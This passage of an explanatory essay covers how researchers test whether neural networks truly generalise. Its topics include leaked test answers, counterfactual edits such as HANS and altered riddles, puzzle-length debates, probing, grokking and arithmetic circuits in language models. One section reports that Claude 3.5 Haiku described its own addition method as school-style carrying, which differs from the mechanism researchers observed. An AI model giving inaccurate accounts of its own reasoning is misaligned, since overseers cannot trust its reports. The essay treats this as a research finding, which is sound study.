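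Singh's experiment shows why this does not rule out leaked answers in the two test sets. In each task, a model had to choose one of four values to complete a database query or a short program, and only a private list determined which value was right. Singh trained two copies of each model and gave each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Singh could then compare each model's results on the same task with and without the leaked answer.

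Without the leak, the models got about 25% right, as expected from guessing. With it, they scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher. The advantage was almost the same after Singh reworded the tasks, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the structure of the database or program. Part of a model's score can therefore come from a leak even when the model does well on altered questions. The effect may differ in size on ordinary tests, where a model can often work out the answer without having seen it before.

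Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a method for detecting training data that needs only a model's output. The model predicts certain words of a document, first without help and then with extracts from similar documents. The extracts usually improve predictions of unfamiliar text but tend to disturb predictions of text the model remembers. On 11 models with known training data, a collection of texts used in training scored higher than an unused one 95% of the time. The unused texts were also newer, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

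The method did not work on the leading commercial models. Two Claude models mostly replied in the style of an assistant instead of continuing the text, and the results for the DeepSeek and Kimi models were unclear. Lau and colleagues point out that a very good model already predicts most words correctly, so the extracts can change little. This makes the newest models harder to check for leaks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of testing methods, concludes that no single method detects every kind of leak.

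### Problems that nobody had solved

The strictest protection against leaks is to test the network on a problem that has no known answer. The invented HMS Google was a small-scale example, but the network could still have relied on similar lists in the news. An unsolved problem in mathematics is a much harder test.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

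The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof. They confirmed that the library's statement of the hypothesis is correct and that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people ran the code without errors, and several independently written programs checked the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

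Claude could not have recalled this proof, because no earlier proof existed, and it is very unlikely to have guessed one. A yes-or-no guess about whether the hypothesis is true would be right half the time, but a proof fails if a single necessary step is wrong.

Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the proof uses, however, and a model may well have learned those from its training data. A method can also reach a model's developers before anyone has published a solution. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had started work on the problem after learning of a method that Buckmaster and Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied this.

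Selection also remains a problem. One valid proof is enough to show that a person and Claude together could prove the Riemann hypothesis, however many attempts failed. It does not give a success rate, because there is no complete list of the problems people have tried with Claude. In August 2026, Anthropic described an earlier attempt on the hypothesis in which Claude did not settle it but found a different new result. A company can publish such a by-product as a success, which makes it even harder to know how many attempts produced nothing.

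The proof also does not measure what Claude can do alone. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote of having found the proof "working with Claude". Testing how much such collaboration matters would require giving the same model other unsolved problems, chosen in advance, with and without a mathematician's help.

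## Tests that change the question

More trials and fresh articles protect against luck and leaks, but a network that counted commas could still pass any number of trials on fresh articles with ordinary lists. To catch it, researchers need articles in which counting commas gives the wrong number of ships. They can create these articles with counterfactual edits, which are changes to an input designed so that the right answer either changes in a known way or stays the same.

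An edit is informative only if rival explanations predict different outputs for it. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

probability of the output if one explanation is true / probability of the same output if the other is true

Suppose someone adds a fifth ship to the frigate article and the network writes "five". A network that counts ships and one that counts commas might each do this 90% of the time. The ratio is then 1, so the output doesn't favour either explanation. Now suppose someone instead joins the original four names with "and" rather than commas, and the network still writes "four". A ship counter might do that 90% of the time and a comma counter 2%, a ratio of 45, so this one answer is better evidence of counting ships than any number of right answers on ordinary lists.

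### Redesigning the ship test

In Liu and Zhao's versions, the surface cues rose and fell with the number of ships. Google released the trained program and its code, so anyone could run a test that varies one without the other.

The version with six frigates is a good starting point because PEGASUS got it wrong, answering "Seven". It may have counted the appearances of "HMS", which total seven with the carrier Ark Royal included, but that method does not match its answers on the shorter lists. This explanation is conjecture, and Liu and Zhao do not propose it. A simpler possibility is that PEGASUS overcounts by one when there are more than five frigates.

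The table shows the answers that several methods would give after various edits. The last column assumes that the network subtracts one from the number of words in the list and halves the result, which works for all the original lists.

| Edit to the article with six frigates | Right answer | One too many above five | Every "HMS" in the article | Commas in the list, plus two | Length of the list |
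|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Remove the sentence about the carrier | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Add a second carrier to that sentence | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Name HMS Chatham twice in the list | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Join all the names with "and" | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Shuffle the names | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Replace the frigates with six hospitals that have two-word names | 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
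| Name twelve frigates | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The two edits to the carrier test the conjecture. If the number fell to six without the carrier and rose to eight with a second one, that would strongly support the conjecture. If it stayed at seven both times, the carrier would not be the cause. Deleting only the letters "HMS" before "Ark Royal" could then show what the network responds to. If that changed the number, the network would be relying on those letters. If the number changed only when the carrier itself was removed, the network would be treating it as one of the ships for sale.

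Shuffling the names doesn't change any method's prediction, so it can't favour one method over another. But if the number did change after a shuffle, none of the methods in the table could fully explain the result. The list of twelve mainly tests range.

Some of these edits are awkward. A reader who sees HMS Chatham twice in one list may suspect a typing error, or think that two ships share the name. Mentioning the ship again in a later sentence would be more natural. The list of hospitals needs different surrounding text, because hospitals can't be towed to a scrapyard.

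Researchers would also have to make each edit in many articles and record the probability of every number word, since an edit can raise the probability of "six" from 30% to 45% without changing the word the model outputs.

### Sentences that share their words

Tests of this kind exposed shortcuts in language networks before PEGASUS existed. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that networks were only checking whether every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", so the shortcut gives the right answer. It gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply the second sentence.

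Training can reinforce the shortcut because it usually gives the right answer. In MNLI, a large collection of training examples for this task, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Many of the 261 contain a word such as "not", so a network could get these right by using another shortcut.

The HANS test consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In half of the pairs, the word-matching rule or a narrower version of it gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. To keep the test fair, the researchers used only plausible events and verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical construction they needed.

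Four networks trained on MNLI did well on its ordinary test set and almost perfectly on the HANS pairs where word matching gives the right answer. On the pairs where it gives the wrong answer, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. A network confused by unusual sentences would also score about 50%, whereas a score near zero means that it is consistently following some rule, and word matching predicts exactly these errors.

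Google's BERT, the best-known of the four, did not always follow the rule. It was wrong on every pair like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", but right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". In both kinds of pair, the first sentence does not imply the second. Other experiments had shown that BERT could match verbs with their subjects, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed but had not learned to use it for this task. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the problem to the training examples. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data reduced the problem.

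HANS targets shortcuts that its makers already suspected. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general method, in which experts make small edits by hand to items from an existing test. The edits usually change the right answer but keep most of the surface cues. One item pairs a photograph of two dogs with a sentence about "two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs". Changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false.

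The researchers did this for ten collections. For many of them, about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 edited items. Leading models of the time did worse on the edited items, in some cases by up to 25%. One of the collections, DROP, asks about numbers in a passage. The most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2, so a network could get some of them right without counting.

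Gardner and colleagues also proposed a stricter score called contrast consistency, under which a model gets credit only if it is right on every item in a set of related edits. A model that ignores an edit and repeats its original answer would be right half the time on pairs with different right answers. That may look like partial success, but its consistency would be zero. Even perfect consistency can't confirm that a model follows the right rule, because nobody can test every possible edit.

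Someone editing a test can also change the rules of a task and leave the question alone. In base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, 27 + 62 is 100. A network that has stored only ordinary sums would answer 89. But most people who add well would also be slower and less accurate in base nine, so a lower score does not prove that someone has only memorised sums. The wrong answers are more useful than the score, because 89 suggests the ordinary rules were used and 101 suggests a slip in applying the new ones.

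### Riddles without the trick

The networks tested in HANS are now very old, but recent models can make a similar mistake. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

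They gave both versions to nine language models, ten times each, and to 100 adults, who each answered six questions on paper.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, on average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

In 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models answered as if the trick were still there. People tended to make the opposite mistake, taking genuine riddles too literally.

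People found the altered riddles much easier than the genuine ones, which helps rule out the explanation that the altered versions are harder. Another check suggests that the models relied on memory. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, whereas general ability should help with both.

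Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models fail to check whether a question's content calls for a trick, though they accept that the models may be making a sensible statistical inference from its form. Almost every text that looks like a riddle does have a trick, and a question such as "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. People who read the same wording were usually not misled by it.

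None of the models used its extended reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. A model might notice that the trick is missing if it could reason for longer. The mistake is also not inherent to language models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63.

### Sixteen right answers

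A model can also pass one version of a question and fail another, or pass a question once and fail it on a second try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both by varying the surface of each problem, as GSM-Symbolic had done for mathematics in 2024, and testing models repeatedly on each version. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four closely related questions. Many involve pictures, including one that requires counting the mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

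Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them, picked at random, are all right is

c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / 360

A stricter measure starts with the chance that four answers picked at random from a model's six tries at a question are all right. One mistake in the six lowers this chance from 100% to 33%, and two lower it to 7%. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance of sixteen right answers out of sixteen. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0%.

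Much of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from requiring sixteen correct answers in a row. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would manage this only 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. The drop alone is therefore not evidence that the models rely on surface features.

A model that lacked an ability would tend to fail all four questions in a family. But when one of the twelve best models made mistakes in a family, they were usually on only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the ability but don't apply it reliably.

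Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 attempts at the other three. It may contain a cue that misleads nearly every model, or it may just be harder. The researchers checked that the edits preserved the logic of the questions, but they gave people only the original question in each family, so there are no human results to help choose between the two explanations.

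Another language model classified 73% of the mistakes as errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position in a picture, which have little to do with familiar wording. In about 8%, the tested model answered the well-known version of a question or accepted a false premise, much as the models did with the altered riddles.

The exam was also meant to find weaknesses and included only questions that at least one model from an earlier group had got wrong, so the scores don't show how often current models make mistakes on everyday requests. People got 90.8% of the original questions right in one try without tools, which is below the single-try scores of the best models. Nobody has tested how often a person would get all sixteen right.

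### When a model fails a longer puzzle

A wrong answer needs as much scrutiny as a right one. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. *The Illusion of Thinking* used puzzles that the researchers could make longer without changing the rules.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Giving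 them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop a general ability to reason.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, argued that the tests were at fault. Its most damaging point was that the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for not solving impossible versions of another puzzle, River Crossing. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

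Lawsen also argued that the models stopped early on the Tower of Hanoi because the list of moves was too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. But Lawsen acknowledged that most of the models failed before nine disks, so the limit itself did not cause those failures.

The Apple researchers revised their paper, leaving out the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. They kept their conclusion, because the models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could run out of space.

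In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) retested both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still had trouble from about eight disks. It did far better on River Crossing than the Apple results suggested. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. Larger puzzles were therefore not always harder, and testing only the smaller boat would have badly underestimated the model.

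Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the tower with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though there were few trials. This shows that a model can produce a correct method and still fail to list the moves. It is weaker evidence that a model can work out the method itself, because programs for this puzzle are common and, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, probably in the training data.

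Even the sudden collapse could occur because the test requires every move to be right, as arithmetic tests require every digit of a long answer to be right. If a model follows the right method but gets one move in a hundred wrong, its chance of completing the puzzle is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and practically zero with ten.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this when they interpret their results. They tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops, often of more than 50%. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. Yet they give the same calculation for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it implies a sharp collapse.

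Independent slips are probably too simple a model as well. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in a network's attention build up over a long task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two constants, a noise level r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When q is 2, it simplifies to

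accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The curve stays flat and then drops steeply, although nothing about the method changes.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks and three models. It usually fitted well, but it was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. A good fit means that the shape of the drop can't show whether a model has a general method, but it doesn't prove them right, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

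*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that solved the same puzzle with twenty disks, which requires just over a million moves. The failures at eight disks were therefore not a limit for such systems.

The "Seven" from PEGASUS is ambiguous in the same way. A network with a sound but slightly noisy counting method could be off by one at six ships, and so could a network that had learned a separate response for each small number. Longer lists would help distinguish the two only if researchers looked at the size of the errors as well as the score. Answers of 11 or 13 for twelve ships would suggest a noisy tally or a good estimate, while an answer of "seven" for every long list would suggest that the network had no method for larger numbers.

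### Edits that are harder than the original

An edit can lower a score just because it makes the text odd. To allow for this, researchers can add a control edit that is equally odd but leaves the cue in place. Suppose a network gets 95% of ordinary lists right, 90% when the ships' names are in capital letters, and 70% when "and" replaces the commas. About 5 points of the last drop may be due to unfamiliar text, which leaves 20 for the missing commas. The subtraction is fair only if the two edits are equally difficult, and the best available check is to test people on both.

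Low human scores on an edited question also need careful interpretation, because the question may be faulty, or it may be fair but hard for people. In the first round of tests for Humanity's First Exam, people got about a fifth of the answers wrong, and a reviewer attributed nearly all of these to human error rather than unclear questions.

An edited test also loses value once it is public. After McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training data, a better score on HANS could mean that the network had learned either grammar or the templates. Kelly and colleagues have published only 112 of their 544 questions for this reason. All five ship articles, however, have been on Google's research blog with their summaries since June 2020, so a current model that gives the right number for HMS Google and HMS Alphabet may have been trained on them.

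## Evidence from inside the network

Even a perfect score on every possible input doesn't show which procedure a network uses. A network that gives the right sum for every pair of whole numbers below 100 might have learned to add, or it might have stored all 10,000 answers.

Researchers who have a network's parameters can also record and change the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. This can show which quantities the network computes and which of them affect its output.

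### Reading a quantity from a network's activity

The formula that recovered sentiment from the network trained on Amazon reviews was a linear readout. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used readouts to find where Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, arrives at the answer to problems such as "226 − 68 =":

1. They ran the model on problems it could solve and recorded the list of numbers that represents each token after each layer.
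2. For one layer and one token, they fitted a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the products. It has a separate set of weights for each of 1,000 possible answers, and the answer with the highest total is the prediction.
3. They tested the formula on problems they had not used to fit it.
4. They repeated this for the other layers and tokens.

The readout was accurate only at the last token, the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the model.

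A readout is itself trained, so it may succeed by learning the task rather than by finding information in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using ELMo, an older language network. They fitted readouts that label each word as one of 45 types, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they made a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The network can't contain these labels, so a readout can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. A readout's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

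| Readout | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small neural network is slightly more accurate, but it learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy reveals little about ELMo. This is one reason to prefer simple readouts, though even the linear formula memorised a lot. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a comparison but objects that this control task rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language. The task always gives "love" the same label, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text.

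Information can also be present in a network that doesn't use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks trained on tasks that require a certain property of a sentence, such as its tense, with networks trained on tasks that don't. Readouts recovered the property about equally well from both. So even if a readout recovered the number of frigates from PEGASUS, the program might not use that number to write its summary. The readout might also be tracking the length of the list rather than the number of frigates, since either would give the right answer in ordinary articles.

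### Changing the activity

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers need a causal intervention, which means changing the internal activity to see whether the output changes. The experiments on sudden abilities did this with attention patterns from a later checkpoint. Nikankin and colleagues instead moved activity from one arithmetic problem to another:

1. They ran the model on a second problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the activity of each component.
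2. They ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activity of one component with the saved version.
3. They measured how much this lowered the probability of 158, the right answer, and raised that of 38, the answer to the other problem.
4. They repeated this for every component, and averaged over many pairs of problems.

They calculated the effect as

effect = ½ · [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

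where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* the same probability after it. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is ½ · (2 + 0.5) = 1.25. For a component that plays no part in the calculation, it is close to zero.

Only a few attention heads had a large effect, and each copied information from one earlier token to the equals sign. Most of the computation took place in the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately after attention has brought in information from the others. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside this group of components with its average. By their measure, the model kept 96% of its performance with only this group intact.

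### Networks that generalise long after memorising

Researchers have come closest to a complete explanation in modular arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 7 makes 4.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In one run, a network trained on half of the division table got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become almost perfect. Power and colleagues named this late generalisation "grokking". A test after 50,000 steps would have suggested that the network had only memorised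 its examples, which was more or less true at that point.

The delay depends on the amount of data. On a harder task, when the training examples covered about 25% to 30% of the table, each one-point reduction in coverage increased the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, reducing coverage from 30% to 25% would make the typical time about six times as long. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks did not generalise in the time available, even when trained on 95% of the table.

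Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Theirs was a transformer with a single layer that added numbers with a modulus of 113, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It uses trigonometry:

1. The network turns each number a into a position on a circle, given by the sine and cosine of the angle 360° · k · a / 113. The whole number k, called the frequency, determines how many times one goes round the circle in counting from 0 to 113.
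2. It combines the positions of the two numbers to get the position of their sum, using rules such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates the cosine of the angle that belongs to a + b − c. This is 1 if c is right and lower otherwise.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

A modulus of 7 is easier to follow. The sum 5 + 4 is 9, which makes 2. With k = 1, the number 5 is at 257° and 4 is at 206°. Together they make 463°, which is the same position as 103°, where 2 is. The scores for all possible answers are:

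| Possible answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads the best wrong answer by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two. The network used five frequencies. The extra frequencies matter more with its modulus of 113, because with only one, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1.

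The evidence that the network uses this procedure is unusually good. The five frequencies stood out in its parameters, and the formula explained 95% of the variation in its scores for all possible answers. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network became much worse, while removing all the others reduced its loss by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas, and the accuracy did not change.

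Once they knew the procedure, they could trace it back through training. One measure was the network's loss when they kept only the five frequencies, and another was its loss on the training sums when they removed them. The measures divided training into three periods, counted in passes through the data:

- **Up to 1,400 passes:** the network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies.
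- **From 1,400 to 9,400:** its scores hardly changed, but removing the frequencies did more and more damage, so the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the procedure.
- **From 9,400 to 14,000:** the remains of the memorised answers disappeared, and accuracy on new sums jumped.

The procedure was therefore in place well before the jump. Nanda and colleagues attribute the jump to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters during training, because the trigonometric procedure works with smaller parameters than the memorised answers. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar constraint. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also describes late generalisation as a competition between a memorising and a generalising part of the network. But weight decay can't be the only cause, since the network in Power and colleagues' million-step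 run generalised without it.

Nanda and colleagues could not have forecast the ability from this hidden progress, because the two measures of it require the five frequencies, which they knew only from the finished network. They also had no way to calculate in advance when the jump would come.

Networks trained with different settings can solve the same task by a different mechanism, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Researchers call the procedure above the "Clock" and one alternative the "Pizza". A perfect score on all 12,769 sums would not show which of the two a network uses.

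Multiplication long seemed to have no such simple explanation, because networks that had learned it appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance came from analysing the networks with a method suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Power and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that the two operations are the same task with the numbers relabelled. When researchers find no pattern inside a network, the reason may be that their method was suited to a different pattern.

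Two other papers extend this work. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both late generalisation and the trigonometric rules in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks designed to represent little other than positions on a circle. This design is expected to let them skip the long memorising period.

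### How language models add

All these networks trained on only one kind of arithmetic. Language models learn to add while predicting ordinary text, and researchers have found less tidy mechanisms inside them.

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, which had done better on common numbers than on rare ones. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly all of its arithmetic. Most of these neurons implement a rule of thumb. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more probable. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each rule slightly raises the score of the right answer, and together they usually give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the model neither memorises sums nor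 follows a proper algorithm.

They tested this by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so missing rules did not cause its mistakes. The rules did, however, support the right answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong.

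Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order. They gave GPT-J and two other models all 10,000 sums of numbers below 100, which the models got right 77% to 98% of the time. The models represent a number a by its position on a line and on four circles at once:

a, cos(360° · a / T), sin(360° · a / T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 36 and 46 share a position because they have the same last digit, but they have different positions along the line.

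To check that GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with one number changed, then replaced its activity for that number with its activity for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.3. When they substituted only the activity predicted by the fitted helix, the score rose by 7.2, compared with 3.1 for a curve without circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. They propose that GPT-J copies the codes for the two numbers to the last token, combines them into the code for the sum in layers 14 to 18, and converts this into an answer in later layers. They could not find the exact calculation that combines the codes, which is the central step in the "Clock" procedure.

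The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with T = 2 will respond to even numbers, and one that takes its input from the line will respond to a range of numbers, so the rules of thumb may partly reflect how single neurons respond to the helix. Nikankin and colleagues would object that the rules use more than positions on circles. It is still disputed whether the model first computes a single code for the sum or whether many rules contribute separately to the answer.

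In 2025 Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on its research site, Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each stand for something recognisable, and traced how these influence one another. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One roughly estimates the sum as near 92. The other looks only at the last digits and uses a stored fact, that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

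The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but it isn't the one the researchers had observed the model using. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to do sums in a separate process. A network's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

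### Do partial rules amount to generalisation?

Claude's two paths would give the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from it, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If the method fails, the answer should be off by exactly ten, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. The method isn't restricted to a fixed list of sums, but if estimates get less precise as numbers grow, it will stop working at some size. A child who can carry digits could add numbers of any length, given enough paper.

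Three points support calling this generalisation. The school method of addition also depends on stored facts, the sums of single digits. Partial rules, unlike stored answers, also work on sums the model has never encountered. And Claude uses its rule for 6 and 9 even in text that isn't written as a sum. The researchers found the rule active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict the year of that volume, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the rule for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

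The objection is that rules for particular ranges, unlike a step the network can repeat, don't help outside those ranges. They also tend to leave gaps that are hard to predict from a few tests, which is consistent with the "fractured understanding" Freeborn describes.

If generalising means being right on new inputs within some range, partial rules that cover the range are enough. It would be odd to demand a single elegant rule when many people don't use one either. But success within the range is then no evidence about inputs outside it. In the ships example, separate rules for two, three, four and five names would count as generalising over lists of those lengths, but they would not cover a list of six.

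### A board inside a network

Some networks seem to keep track of a whole situation, not just a number. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a disc turns over when the opponent encloses it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called OthelloGPT to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The network, which Krakauer and colleagues named as their best candidate for emergence, received no rules and no picture of the board. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, so the network needed another way to tell which moves were legal.

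Readouts recovered the state of the board from the network's activity. When the researchers altered this internal board, the predicted moves changed to fit, which is evidence that the network uses it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that simple linear readouts also work, but the result depends on whether discs are described as black or white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A failed readout may therefore mean only that the network represents the situation in other terms.

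*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that such results support the idea that language models can learn the rules of a system as well as patterns in its output. This could be true even if, as some object, OthelloGPT has only a collection of rules of thumb, because many local rules can together keep track of a board.

### Orbits without gravity

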